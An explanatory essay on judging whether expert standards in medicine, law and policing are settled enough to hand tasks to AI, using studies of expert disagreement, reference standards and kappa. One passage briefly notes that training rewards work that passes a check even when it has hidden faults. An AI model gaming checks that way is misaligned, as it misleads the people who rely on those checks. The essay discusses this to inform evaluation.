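# Judging whether a field's standards are settled enough to delegate its work to AI

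## What it means for a field's standards to be settled

A standard of good practice is what a field's competent members consider the right way to do a task, whether or not anyone has written it down. The standard is settled when those members share it and can apply it to new cases with the same result. Professions rely on such standards to train newcomers and judge mistakes. A hospital or court that hands a decision to an AI system also needs a standard for judging whether the system decided well, and it usually has to take that standard from the people who used to make the decision.

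How much there is to borrow depends on the work. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and screening programs look for the damage in photographs. A grader places each photograph on a five-step scale that runs from no disease through mild, moderate and severe to proliferative, the most advanced stage. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) explain in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* that telling a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) from a small hemorrhage can make the difference between mild and moderate. The three retina specialists in their study graded nearly 2,000 photographs separately and then met to discuss the ones they disagreed on. Many of the disagreements arose because dust on a lens looked like a lesion, someone had overlooked a microaneurysm, or the scale's definitions left the border between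 two grades vague. The specialists agreed on tighter definitions within the existing scale, and many of the disagreements went away.

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court made reasonableness the constitutional test for a police officer's use of force, judged from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene and without hindsight. The Court described the test as "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application". In Seattle, two reviews of the same cases reached very different results. The Justice Department concluded in 2011 that the city's police had used unconstitutional force in 20% of serious incidents. Two researchers, Hickman and Atherley, found 3.5% potentially unconstitutional, according to Stewart's *A Quantitative Method for the Analysis of Constitutional Factors* (2013). The department declined to describe its method in depth, so outsiders couldn't determine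 why the results differed. Hickman told the radio station KBIA (2012) that definitions of excessive force vary widely and that he suspected the department's was too broad. The comparison is rough, and Stewart's paper is openly critical of the department, but carelessness alone probably doesn't explain a nearly sixfold gap.

### Agreed, checkable and correct

Experts can agree on an answer, the work can be checkable, and the answer can be correct. Work is checkable if someone other than the person or system that did it can establish its quality. Any of these three properties can hold without the other two. Concluding that retinal grading has right answers and that judging force has none confuses them.

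In one example from retinal grading, the answer key rested only on agreement among three specialists. Before they discussed their grades, their majority vote missed 11.9% of the photographs that they later graded as moderate disease or worse. They discussed only photographs on which at least one of them had disagreed, so any that all three misread would have gone into the answer key uncorrected, and no one knows how many there were.

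Radiologists often disagree about the same mammogram, but their readings can still be checked, because a biopsy or a long follow-up can show who was right. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) cites an estimate that first readings miss up to 12% of breast cancers in the United States.

A question can have a correct answer that experts can't agree on or prove. Sepsis, the runaway inflammation that can follow a severe infection, may be an example because it has no definitive test. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) gave written cases to 94 physicians, most of them intensive-care specialists. One case described a patient with suspected pneumonia, a history of heart failure, and shock. About 49% of the physicians diagnosed severe sepsis or septic shock. If there is a fact about whether infection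 caused such a patient's organs to fail, about half of these physicians were right, but none of them could have proved it to the others.

It is less clear what a correct assessment of police conduct would be, beyond the judgment of the people whose view counts. A research project on traffic stops in Los Angeles studied a related question, whether officers in body-camera footage treat drivers with respect. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (2026) describes raters from three groups: people with law-enforcement experience, people with a history of arrest or incarceration, and people with neither. An earlier paper on the project, *Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* (2024), adds that the researchers tried to make it less likely that raters with different perspectives would persuade one another. The retina specialists, by contrast, had talked until they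 agreed. Both choices make sense because the disagreements have different sources. A specialist who overlooks a microaneurysm can see it once a colleague points to it, but a rater who finds an officer's tone contemptuous may not have overlooked anything.

A task may also have several acceptable answers. FLETC's *Part II*, a training text from the centers that teach US federal police, contrasts "perfect answers" with a "range of reasonableness". Experts could agree entirely on which answers are reasonable and still choose different ones. Simply counting matching answers would make this look like disagreement.

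A settled standard, then, is one that people share and can apply repeatedly. It may still be wrong.

### Why the task is the unit to judge

It isn't useful to ask whether medicine as a whole is settled enough for AI, because medical tasks differ in how much judgment they require. Renewing a prescription for a patient whose condition hasn't changed depends mostly on things a second person can look up, such as the drug, the dose, the patient's other medicines and the date of the last blood test. Diagnosing sepsis requires a physician to decide whether there is an infection, whether an organ is failing, and whether the infection is causing the failure.

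Ignorance of the definitions doesn't explain why physicians disagreed about sepsis. Rhee and colleagues described each patient's whole hospital course, so nobody had to guess at an early stage. Physicians who felt strongly confident in using the consensus definitions agreed with one another no better than the full group did. Only one of the written explanations for not diagnosing severe sepsis showed a misunderstanding of the definition. The sample was small and mostly academic, and about 17% of those contacted completed the survey. Professional societies revised the definitions around the time the study came out, but clinicians must still judge whether an infection is present and responsible.

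Tasks differ in this way even within one specialty. Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large US hospital while its managers, themselves practicing radiologists, evaluated five AI tools. Biopsies could in principle settle who was right for the two breast-imaging tools, but nothing could for a tool that estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. Physicians estimate bone age by matching the X-ray to the nearest picture in an atlas, but different hospitals use different atlases, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on a second look.

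Even a single task may be too coarse a unit for judging whether standards are settled. The sepsis survey included a deliberately plain case, a patient with bacteria in the blood who went into shock and died of multiple organ failure, and 90 of the 94 physicians called it septic shock. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed a large dataset of physicians grading AI answers to health questions. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how contested their cases were, and most of the variation lay in the individual case.

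This suggests delegating a task's plain cases to the AI and having it escalate the rest to a person. That only works if something can recognize a contested case in advance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict the splits from features such as wording and length and did little better than chance. They note that other researchers had more success with retinal images, so the difficulty may be specific to open-ended questions.

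### Levels of delegation

Delegation here means letting AI do a task at one of three levels: it advises, it drafts and a person signs, or it acts and people audit afterwards. Tools in the hospital study show the range. One circled suspicious regions on mammograms for the radiologist to consider, which is advice. The bone-age tool filled in a report template, which is a draft. A third sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal so that the department could read urgent ones sooner. This is close to acting, but the tool affected only the order of the queue, and a radiologist still made every diagnosis. One manager accepted false alarms as long as the tool didn't miss urgent cases.

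A gate is a condition that an AI system must meet before it may move to a higher level of delegation. An eye-screening service might let software draft grades for a year, and let it send patients home without a clinician seeing them only after it had matched a panel of specialists on several thousand photographs. The service would be testing the software while assuming that the panel's answers are worth matching. A gate can also test whether the field's standards are settled. This is more necessary at higher levels of delegation, because a person who signs each draft can use their own judgment where a standard has gaps, but an auditor who reviews the work afterwards needs a standard to check it against.

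There are three signs that such a gate might look for:

- Agreement between experts. The usual measure is inter-rater agreement, how often independent experts give the same answer on the same case. Researchers often report it as kappa, which corrects for chance so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.
- Outcome feedback, meaning information about how a decision turned out, returned to those who made it. It gives a field the chance to discover that its shared view is mistaken.
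- Codified protocols, which are written procedures that lay down what to do, in what order and under which conditions.

None of these is enough by itself. Most police agencies have written rules on force, for instance, but the rules differ. *Assessing Police Use-of-Force Policy and Outcomes* (2016), from NIJ, the US Justice Department's research arm, describes a survey in which 80% of agencies used a "continuum", a ranked series of tactics for officers to move through as the situation requires. Those agencies arranged the tactics in 123 different ways. Sutton and Dahir (2025), in *Police Use of Force Policies Across America*, found that 48% of departments in the 100 largest cities had adopted some version of a "necessary" standard, which is stricter than the constitutional one.

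### The reference standard

AI makes it pressing to know whether a field's standards are settled, because developers train a system on many examples with the answers attached, then measure how often its own answers match on examples it hasn't seen. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* explains, the same body of answers is used for both training and testing. If the field's standard is unsettled, developers have no definite answers to use for either. Developers tend to call the correct answers "ground truth", but the more careful term is reference standard, the answer that evaluators treat as correct when they score a test, an expert or an AI system. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) points out that reporting guidance now prefers that term where labels can be uncertain, and cites a study in which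 an AI system's measured accuracy depended heavily on who sat on the reference panel.

People can set a reference standard by taking a majority vote, asking a senior colleague to break ties, or having the experts argue until they agree. The choice matters because a cruder standard, such as a majority vote, can hide most of a real improvement. Krause and colleagues gave their retinal software sharper images and measured how much better it detected mild or worse disease. The gain was slight when they scored the software against the majority vote. When they used the answers that the specialists reached by discussion, the score rose from 0.952 to 0.984, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

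Practice is uneven. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets that developers and researchers used to test eye-imaging AI. One grader supplied the answers for 17% of them, two for 26%, and three or more for 25%; the number was not reported for the remaining third or so. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a national screening study, the researchers accepted the shared grade as correct when the algorithm and the local grader agreed and no specialist had adjudicated the image. If the algorithm and the grader made the same mistake on such an image, both would be scored as correct.

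The problem also occurs outside medicine, even when there is a written policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes people labeling 120 conversations between customers and an AI agent, partly for whether the agent had followed a policy. They disagreed on at least one label in 62 of them. The sample was chosen to cover different patterns of disagreement among automated evaluators, so it may be harder to label than usual.

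Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, work out what disagreement does to a test score. Let *p* be the share of experts who choose the majority answer on a yes-or-no question, and let the majority answer be the reference standard. Assume that another expert with the same training would also choose it with probability *p*, independently on each question. Then

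expected accuracy of an expert = *p*

while a coin toss scores 0.5 whatever *p* is. With *p* at 0.9, an expert has a 99% chance of getting at least 80 out of 100. With *p* at 0.6, that chance is under 2 in 100,000, and the expert's expected lead over the coin has shrunk from 40 points to 10.

They then tested the idea on chest X-rays that five radiologists had labeled, comparing three other radiologists with several AI models. One question was whether the image showed a medical device such as a tube. On images where all five agreed, the other radiologists scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, and two of the leading models trailed by more than 22 points. On images where the five had split three to two, the radiologists fell to 0.72. The models stayed at about 0.76 and so came out ahead, but only because the answer key was less informative for these images.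 Averaging over both kinds of image would make the models look much closer to the radiologists than they were on the images with a dependable answer.

Elangovan and colleagues also argue that a tie-breaker's verdict is only one more opinion, since another tie-breaker might have ruled the other way. That seems right for judgment calls, but it is less convincing for the retinal photographs, where looking again revealed lesions that had been missed the first time.

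Whether an AI performs well enough is a separate question from whether its field knows what good work is. The hospital managers started with the first question and moved on to the second without planning to. The tools' published accuracy was high, but the managers' pilots went badly. The brain-tumor tool, which was meant to outline tumors on scans, included part of the scalp. Looking for the reason, the managers put an outline by their own expert on the screen and found that they couldn't agree on that either. "I have no idea how good we [experts] are," said a manager who was assessing the bone-age tool.

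The managers' next decisions don't fit a simple rule that unsettled work should stay with people. The two breast tools stalled. The pilots could have checked them against biopsy but had mostly used one radiologist's opinion, and the managers couldn't tell whether the benefits justified the risks. The bone-age and brain-tumor tools moved toward adoption, partly because the managers thought so little of their existing methods. One manager said of measuring tumors that "almost anything would be an improvement". She may well have been right, but the department would have had trouble confirming it without an agreed way to outline a tumor.

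## Theories of when expert work can be checked and handed over

The hospital managers might have predicted from several older theories that their own experts would disagree. Psychologists have studied which kinds of work let people become reliably skilled, while organization theorists and lawyers have studied what competent people still disagree about. More recently, AI researchers have asked which tasks a machine can learn.

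### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposing views of professional intuition. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he stayed confident in his predictions even after the training school's statistics showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Klein studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would play out, and used it if they saw no problem. The two men expected to disagree, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) presents a shared account of when to trust a professional's intuition.

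Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009) treats intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings a stored pattern to mind. Skilled intuition therefore requires an environment with valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of the cues they used. Some of these cues weren't in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a training program. So good practice can exist before anyone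 has written it down, and careful interviews with experts can sometimes document it.

Stock pickers fail the first condition because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict it. Long-term political forecasters fail it too. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. An uncertain field can still meet the condition. Poker players, for example, lose many hands but can still learn which bets are good.

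An expert's confidence doesn't show which kind of environment they are working in. Professionals can feel just as sure of a guess as of a skilled judgment, and many are skilled at only part of their job. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) shows that how well an expert performs can depend heavily on how the task is worded. A financial analyst can estimate what a company's shares are worth now, because a fairly simple rule captures the best estimate, but can't reliably predict how the price will change.

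Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that researchers were paying too little attention to the task. He found good performance among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. The tasks that experts did well tended to have these features:

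- They concerned things more than human behavior, and the things held still.
- The problems were fairly predictable and came up repeatedly.
- Feedback and objective analysis were available, and people could break a problem into parts.
- Experts agreed about what they were looking at, and decision aids were common.

The list includes both possible causes and possible results of skill. For example, agreement about what they see may help experts perform well, or it may come from having learned to see it properly. A task's features can also change, as they did when the retina specialists tightened their definitions.

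It is hard to say that court judges perform poorly without some measure of a good ruling. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, later argued that researchers should assess expertise through the specific tasks that experts in a field carry out. Where nobody can confirm the right answer, researchers can look for consistency instead. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* describes an approach by Weiss and Shanteau that defines experts as people who treat similar problems alike and different problems differently. This consistency can be measured without an answer key, but it doesn't show that the experts' answers are correct. Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can reason with perfect consistency and still predict nothing.

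### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Even rapid, plentiful feedback can mislead. In the early 20th century, a New York physician became known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He was invariably right because he was infecting them himself, by examining their tongues with his fingers and not washing his hands between patients.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce "wicked" learning environments, where feedback is missing, poor or misleading, as opposed to "kind" ones, where it is accurate and plentiful. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) sharpens the distinction by comparing the cases people learn from with the cases they later have to judge. The environment is kind if the two match or differ only by chance, and wicked if they differ systematically.

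Their example is a personnel manager who hires only applicants scoring above 10 on a test, and so never sees how the low scorers would have done. If the new hires also get excellent mentors, they will do well partly because of the mentoring, but the manager will credit the test. If the local university then lowers its admission standards, the applicants will change without the manager noticing. Collecting more records of the same kind might not help, and software trained on the manager's files would have the same gaps.

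A profession can sometimes learn what its individual members can't. Larrick and Feiler note that an emergency physician rarely hears how patients fared in the long run, while medicine as a whole can run controlled experiments and teach the results to newcomers. So it makes sense to consider the feedback a field gets as well as the feedback each practitioner gets. Neither kind guarantees sound practice, since doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries.

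### Where algorithms do better, and where the two authors still differ

Kahneman and Klein's evidence suggests that AI's use need not be limited to work at which experts are skilled. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared clinicians' judgments with mechanical ones such as formulas. The mechanical judgments were better in 63 studies and the clinicians' in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Formulas help most when cues are weak, because they detect faint regularities and apply them consistently. They also help in highly predictable settings, where a person's main weakness is an occasional lapse of attention.

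Kahneman and Klein give loan approval as a case where algorithms should replace people, and largely have. They set strict conditions for such a replacement, including a reliable and measurable criterion of success, a body of similar past cases, and circumstances that are unlikely to change. Lenders can measure success by counting defaults, but anyone building a formula for reasonable force would first have to decide what to count. Kahneman and Klein also want people to keep supervising the algorithm, though they warn that operators become more passive when it is in charge. This is a problem for any arrangement in which AI drafts and a person signs.

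Kahneman and Klein never fully agreed about written procedures. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that he wants his pilot to use a checklist before takeoff but is less enthusiastic about checklists in ambiguous situations. People following a checklist act when a condition holds, and it can take expertise to see whether it does. Kahneman replied that people need checklists most when a situation is hard to predict, because a list may keep them from becoming overconfident. He was also warier than Klein of experts' intuitions about problems they hadn't met before.

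### Agreement about goals and about causes

Most of this psychology assumes that everyone knows what success looks like. The organization theorists James Thompson and Arthur Tuden dropped that assumption in a 1959 essay, *Strategies, Structures, and Processes of Organizational Decision*. They classified decisions by whether the people involved agree on the outcome they want and whether they agree on what causes what. This gives four cells, each with its own way of deciding. MDWiki's *James D. Thompson* uses their label "computational" for decisions where preferences and causes are both clear. The other three ways of deciding are judgment, compromise and inspiration. The tasks below are illustrations, and some placements are arguable.

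| | Medicine | Law | Aviation | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agree on goal and causes** (computation) | Adjusting a drug dose for weak kidneys | Working out a filing deadline | Calculating the fuel for a planned flight | Checking a license plate against a list of stolen cars |
| **Agree on goal, disagree on causes** (judgment) | Deciding whether infection explains a patient's organ failure | Predicting whether a defendant will return for trial | Tracing an intermittent fault in an engine | Deciding where to search for a missing child |
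| **Disagree on goal, agree on causes** (compromise) | Continuing life support when recovery is impossible | Prosecuting a dying man for an old crime | Choosing which suburb a noisy flight path will cross | Clearing a peaceful protest that blocks a road |
| **Disagree on both** (inspiration) | Prescribing opioids for unexplained chronic pain | Sentencing a teenager for a violent crime | Letting airliners fly with one pilot | Stopping and searching people in a high-crime area |

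Computation is the easiest work to delegate, since a second person can redo the sum. In the judgment row, events may eventually show who was right, and a system that has learned from many past cases could outperform the people it advises. In the compromise row, software can map exactly how much noise each flight path would bring to each suburb, but the residents will still disagree about which suburb should bear it, so someone with authority has to decide.

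The scheme sorts tasks by what people believe, so bloodletting would have counted as computation because the doctors shared a goal and a theory of disease.

### Rules, open-ended standards and disputed words

In law, writing a norm as a rule can reduce disagreement about how to apply it. A rule ("55 mph") fixes the answer in advance, while an open-ended standard ("drive reasonably") leaves it to judgment. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), treated the choice as mainly about when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers who write a rule do that work once, before anyone acts. Under an open-ended standard, courts do it afterwards, and people who want to know sooner must pay for advice. Rules therefore tend to be worth the effort of writing when similar situations arise often, and open-ended standards tend to be better when situations are rare or varied.

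By this reasoning, the argument for writing a rule is stronger when a system handles thousands of similar cases. But a rule can lead people to agree on how to apply it even if they disagree about whether it is a good rule. Two officers with a radar gun will agree on who broke the speed limit, though they may disagree about who was driving dangerously.

Rules also leave some cases undecided. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, which is in the settled core of the word "vehicle". Roller skates and toy cars are in an uncertain fringe, which Hart called the penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave two reasons why every rule has such a fringe. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't settled what they want in the cases they missed. If a child brings an electric toy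 car to the park, somebody has to decide whether quiet matters more than the child's fun, and measuring the car's noise would help with that decision but wouldn't settle it.

Lon Fuller, Hart's best-known critic on this point, doubted that even the core was so secure. He imagined residents who wanted to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but whether the rule forbids it seems to depend on the rule's purpose. This matters for any plan to let AI handle a task's plain cases, because a case can look plain from the wording alone and still depend on the rule's purpose.

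W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people will always dispute the proper meaning of some words, such as "democracy" and "art". People use these words to praise things that have many parts, and they can reasonably rank those parts in different orders. One person calls a country democratic because citizens can vote out the government, while another, who may know the same facts, withholds the word because wealth is unequal. Gallie thought such disputes were genuine, with real arguments on each side, even though no argument would end them.

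More evidence may not settle disagreements about what counts as "respect" or "reasonable force". Two raters of traffic stops could watch the same footage many times and still differ if one cares most about courtesy and the other about whether the driver was free to object. *The Uncertain Judge* (Cox, 2023) describes the same difficulty for a single person. Its judge knows all the relevant facts, laws and theories of how to decide cases, but still doesn't know what to do because the theories conflict and she isn't certain which is correct.

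This argument is easy to overuse, because a field could excuse sloppy work by calling its central concept contested. Even a contested word like "reasonable" has clear cases, since hardly anyone would apply it to beating a handcuffed man who is lying still. A field can find out what kind of disagreement it has by giving everyone the same facts and time to discuss them. The retina specialists mostly came to agree when they did this.

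### What AI can learn and what people can safely delegate

*What Can Machine Learning Do?* (2017), by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, listed features that made a task suitable for machine learning. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, and clear feedback with definable goals. It should tolerate errors, change slowly, and need neither physical dexterity nor a detailed explanation of each decision. It also shouldn't require long chains of reasoning or broad common sense, though this limit applies less now that AI models reason through long and difficult problems. The requirement for clear feedback remains more relevant, and it closely resembles Kahneman and Klein's second condition.

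In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, focused almost entirely on that demand. His "verifier's law" holds that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how easily someone can verify the results. This is because in reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts, a check scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Wei wants a check that takes seconds, can run on many attempts at once, tracks quality closely, and can rank solutions from better to worse. His first criterion, though, is that "everyone agrees what good solutions are".

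A sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check, while a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test. Wei adds that people can make checking easier by preparing materials such as an answer key for a mathematics problem or tests for a program. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, likewise calls verifiability the feature that best predicts what AI can learn. In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, Karpathy explains that a system needs to be able to start over, make many attempts and receive a reward.

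Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also observes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. If so, the record contains too few hard-to-verify tasks to show how much worse AI would do on them. The mechanism he describes is convincing, but the strict proportion is better read as a rule of thumb.

Even if Wei is right about training, an easily verified task may be unsafe to delegate, because a system's answers can be easy to check during training but not when a patient depends on them. A developer can train mammogram software on old images whose answers are already known, and a computer can score thousands of attempts almost instantly. When the software reads a new patient's mammogram, nobody knows the answer yet, so the hospital relies on the software's record with earlier patients and on the new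 patient being like them.

The check may also miss things that people care about. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, but that check doesn't show whether the site stores passwords safely. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on AI risk, argues that ordinary shopping is full of such failures because buyers don't know which defects to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Training can make the problem worse because it rewards whatever passes the check, including work with hidden faults. Alperen Keles, whose writing Wei recommends, asks whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system. If they wouldn't, passing the tests shows only that a program meets one person's idea of what it should do.

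Developers can make a contested question easy to verify by taking a vote. Suppose a panel rates whether officers in a thousand videos were respectful, and the majority view becomes the answer key. A computer could then score a model's ratings instantly. But the model would learn to predict the majority view, and its score would not reflect the raters' unresolved disagreement.

People can also delegate work they can't check at the time, such as approving loans. No one knows on the day of approval whether a borrower will repay, but a lender can limit its loss on each loan, count the defaults later and adjust the approval formula. Easy verification therefore mainly helps in training AI to do a task. It also makes delegation safer when the check covers what matters and someone can run it before a mistake does lasting harm.

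### Predictions that studies can test

These theories were mostly built from examples, but they commit their authors to claims that could turn out false.

- If Shanteau is right, experts should agree more about stable objects than about human behavior. Hart's account implies that within a single task they should agree on core cases and split on the fringe.
- Shared evidence and discussion should bring experts together when they differ about causes, and do much less when they differ about goals.
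- Experience should improve accuracy where people learn promptly and clearly how their decisions turned out. Elsewhere it may only make them more confident.
- Klein's view implies that checklists help most with repetitive work in predictable settings, and Kahneman's that they help most where prediction is hard.
- Wei's law implies that AI will do best, compared with experts, on questions with quickly checkable answers. Kahneman and Klein would also expect it to beat experts on some very unpredictable tasks, provided that someone has recorded the outcomes. If AI did equally well on open questions that nobody can score without argument, verification would matter less than Wei thinks, though it would be hard to establish that AI had done well.

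## Studies of how far experts agree with one another

Researchers can test some of these predictions with little effort by giving the same cases to several experts, keeping them from conferring, and counting how often their answers match. The count alone can be misleading, because two people who know nothing about a subject will still match some of the time, and they will match very often if both give one particular answer to nearly every case.

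### Kappa

Kappa corrects for matches that would happen anyway:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases on which two experts gave the same answer. Chance agreement is the share on which they would be expected to match if each had said yes as often as they actually did, but to randomly chosen cases.

Imagine two clinics. In each one, doctors A and B separately review the same 100 requests to renew a prescription.

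| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 45 | 80 |
| Both refuse | 40 | 5 |
| Only A approves | 7 | 7 |
| Only B approves | 8 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.31 |

In the first clinic, A approves 52 requests and B approves 53. By chance they would both approve 0.52 × 0.53 of the requests and both refuse 0.48 × 0.47 of them, so chance agreement is 0.5012. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.5012) / (1 − 0.5012), or about 0.70. In the second clinic, they approve 87 and 88 requests. Chance agreement is 0.87 × 0.88 + 0.13 × 0.12 = 0.7812, and kappa falls to about 0.31.

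The doctors disagree on 15 requests in each clinic, but in the second clinic they rarely agree on what to refuse. Of the 20 requests that at least one doctor refused there, both refused only 5. Software that approved everything would match doctor A on 87 of the 100 requests, compared with 85 for doctor B, but its kappa would be zero. Anyone who sets a threshold for agreement, as Utah has for AI that renews prescriptions, therefore needs to look at the refusals separately.

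A low kappa doesn't prove that the experts are careless. Afrasyab (2026) notes in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* that kappa drops when one label dominates, and so reports a second statistic beside it. The second clinic had so few refusals that a handful of honest disagreements is enough to lower kappa.

There is also no agreed value at which kappa becomes good enough. Rhee and colleagues counted anything under 0.40 as poor and anything above 0.75 as strong. The psychiatrists who ran trials of their profession's diagnostic manual in the 2010s called 0.40 to 0.59 "good", although leading researchers in the field had accepted only values above 0.7 in the 1970s. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter published before the trial results, objected that other doctors described such values as poor. It cited a study of children's skin lesions that described 0.39 to 0.43 that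 way. These cutoffs are all conventions, and none takes account of what happens to a patient when two doctors disagree.

### ICC and three kinds of noise

When experts give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the cases and not from the raters:

ICC = case variance / (case variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

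Suppose several doctors score the severity of a rash. Differences between patients contribute a variance of 0.6, differences in the doctors' general strictness contribute 0.1, and everything else contributes 0.3. The ICC is 0.6 / 1.0, or 0.6. If the same doctors then score patients who closely resemble one another, so that differences between patients contribute only 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. The doctors are exactly as consistent as before, but the ICC falls because, like kappa, it depends on the cases as well as the experts.

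In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation in judgment into three kinds. Level noise is a difference in overall strictness, such as one judge giving longer sentences on average than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. One judge may be harsh on fraud and gentle with young offenders, while a colleague with the same average does the reverse. Occasion noise is inconsistency within one person, such as a judge who would have decided the same case differently on another day. In the ICC formula, level noise is the rater variance. Pattern noise and occasion noise are both in the leftover term, and researchers can separate them only by having someone judge the same case twice.

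Level noise is easy to see once people have rated the same cases. Afrasyab deleted part of the user's message from a set of health questions, then asked two clinicians whether each of 50 AI replies dealt properly with the gap. One clinician thought 52% of the replies did, and the other 70%. In the sepsis survey, 17% of the physicians diagnosed severe sepsis or septic shock in just one of the five patients, while 3% diagnosed it in all five.

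### Breast biopsies and eye photographs

In an unusually careful study of breast pathology, *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 pathologists from eight US states each diagnosed 60 biopsies from a pool of 240, working alone from a single slide per biopsy. They classified each biopsy as benign, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), or invasive cancer. Three internationally known specialists set the reference standard by reading every slide separately and then discussing those they disagreed on.

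The pathologists matched the panel 75.3% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between the four diagnoses. Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2017), in a follow-up titled *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, gave 49 pathologists the same slides again at least nine months later and checked whether they repeated their own diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Pathologists matching the panel | Panel members' first readings matching the panel's final answer | Pathologists repeating their own diagnosis |
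|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 91% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% | 92% |

On atypia, pathologists contradicted themselves almost as often as they contradicted the panel. This looks more like occasion noise on slides close to a border between categories than a disagreement between rival schools of pathology, since a pathologist presumably belongs to the same school in both years. Elmore and colleagues describe a continuum from benign to malignant on which the profession has imposed boundaries, and they gave participants no standard definitions of the categories.

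The 75% figure understates the agreement an ordinary patient can expect, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately filled 60% of the set with atypia and DCIS, which are much rarer in practice. In *Variability in Pathologists' Interpretations of Individual Breast Biopsy Slides* (2016), the group reweighted its results to the usual mix of biopsies, and the expected agreement with the panel rose to about 92%. The choice of slides also matters in other research. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, an evidence review, describes studies of how often pathologists mistake benign tissue for DCIS. The rate was never above 3.2% in studies that took slides consecutively or by random or stratified sampling, but it reached 34% in one that used cases already sent for a second opinion.

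Specialists also disagree about atypia. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (2024), El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues gave 13 British and Irish breast experts ten slides that a local group had already failed to agree on. The experts only had to say whether atypia was present, and their kappa was 0.22. It rose to 0.6 after two online meetings, though with ten slides the true value could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.92. The meetings showed that some experts had been treating one feature, cells that no longer line up in the same direction, as evidence for atypia, while others had been treating it as evidence against.

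The majority changed sides on two of the ten slides. One went from 10–3 in favor of atypia to 6–3 against, with fewer people voting the second time. An answer key built from the first vote would have marked the experts' later opinion as wrong. The diagnosis also affects a patient's care. British guidelines recommend another biopsy for a patient with this kind of atypia and, if that finds no cancer, five years of annual mammograms, while a patient without it returns to routine screening. All ten women had benign tissue at the next procedure and a normal mammogram a year later, but this doesn't establish who was right, since atypia mainly indicates a risk of cancer further in the future.

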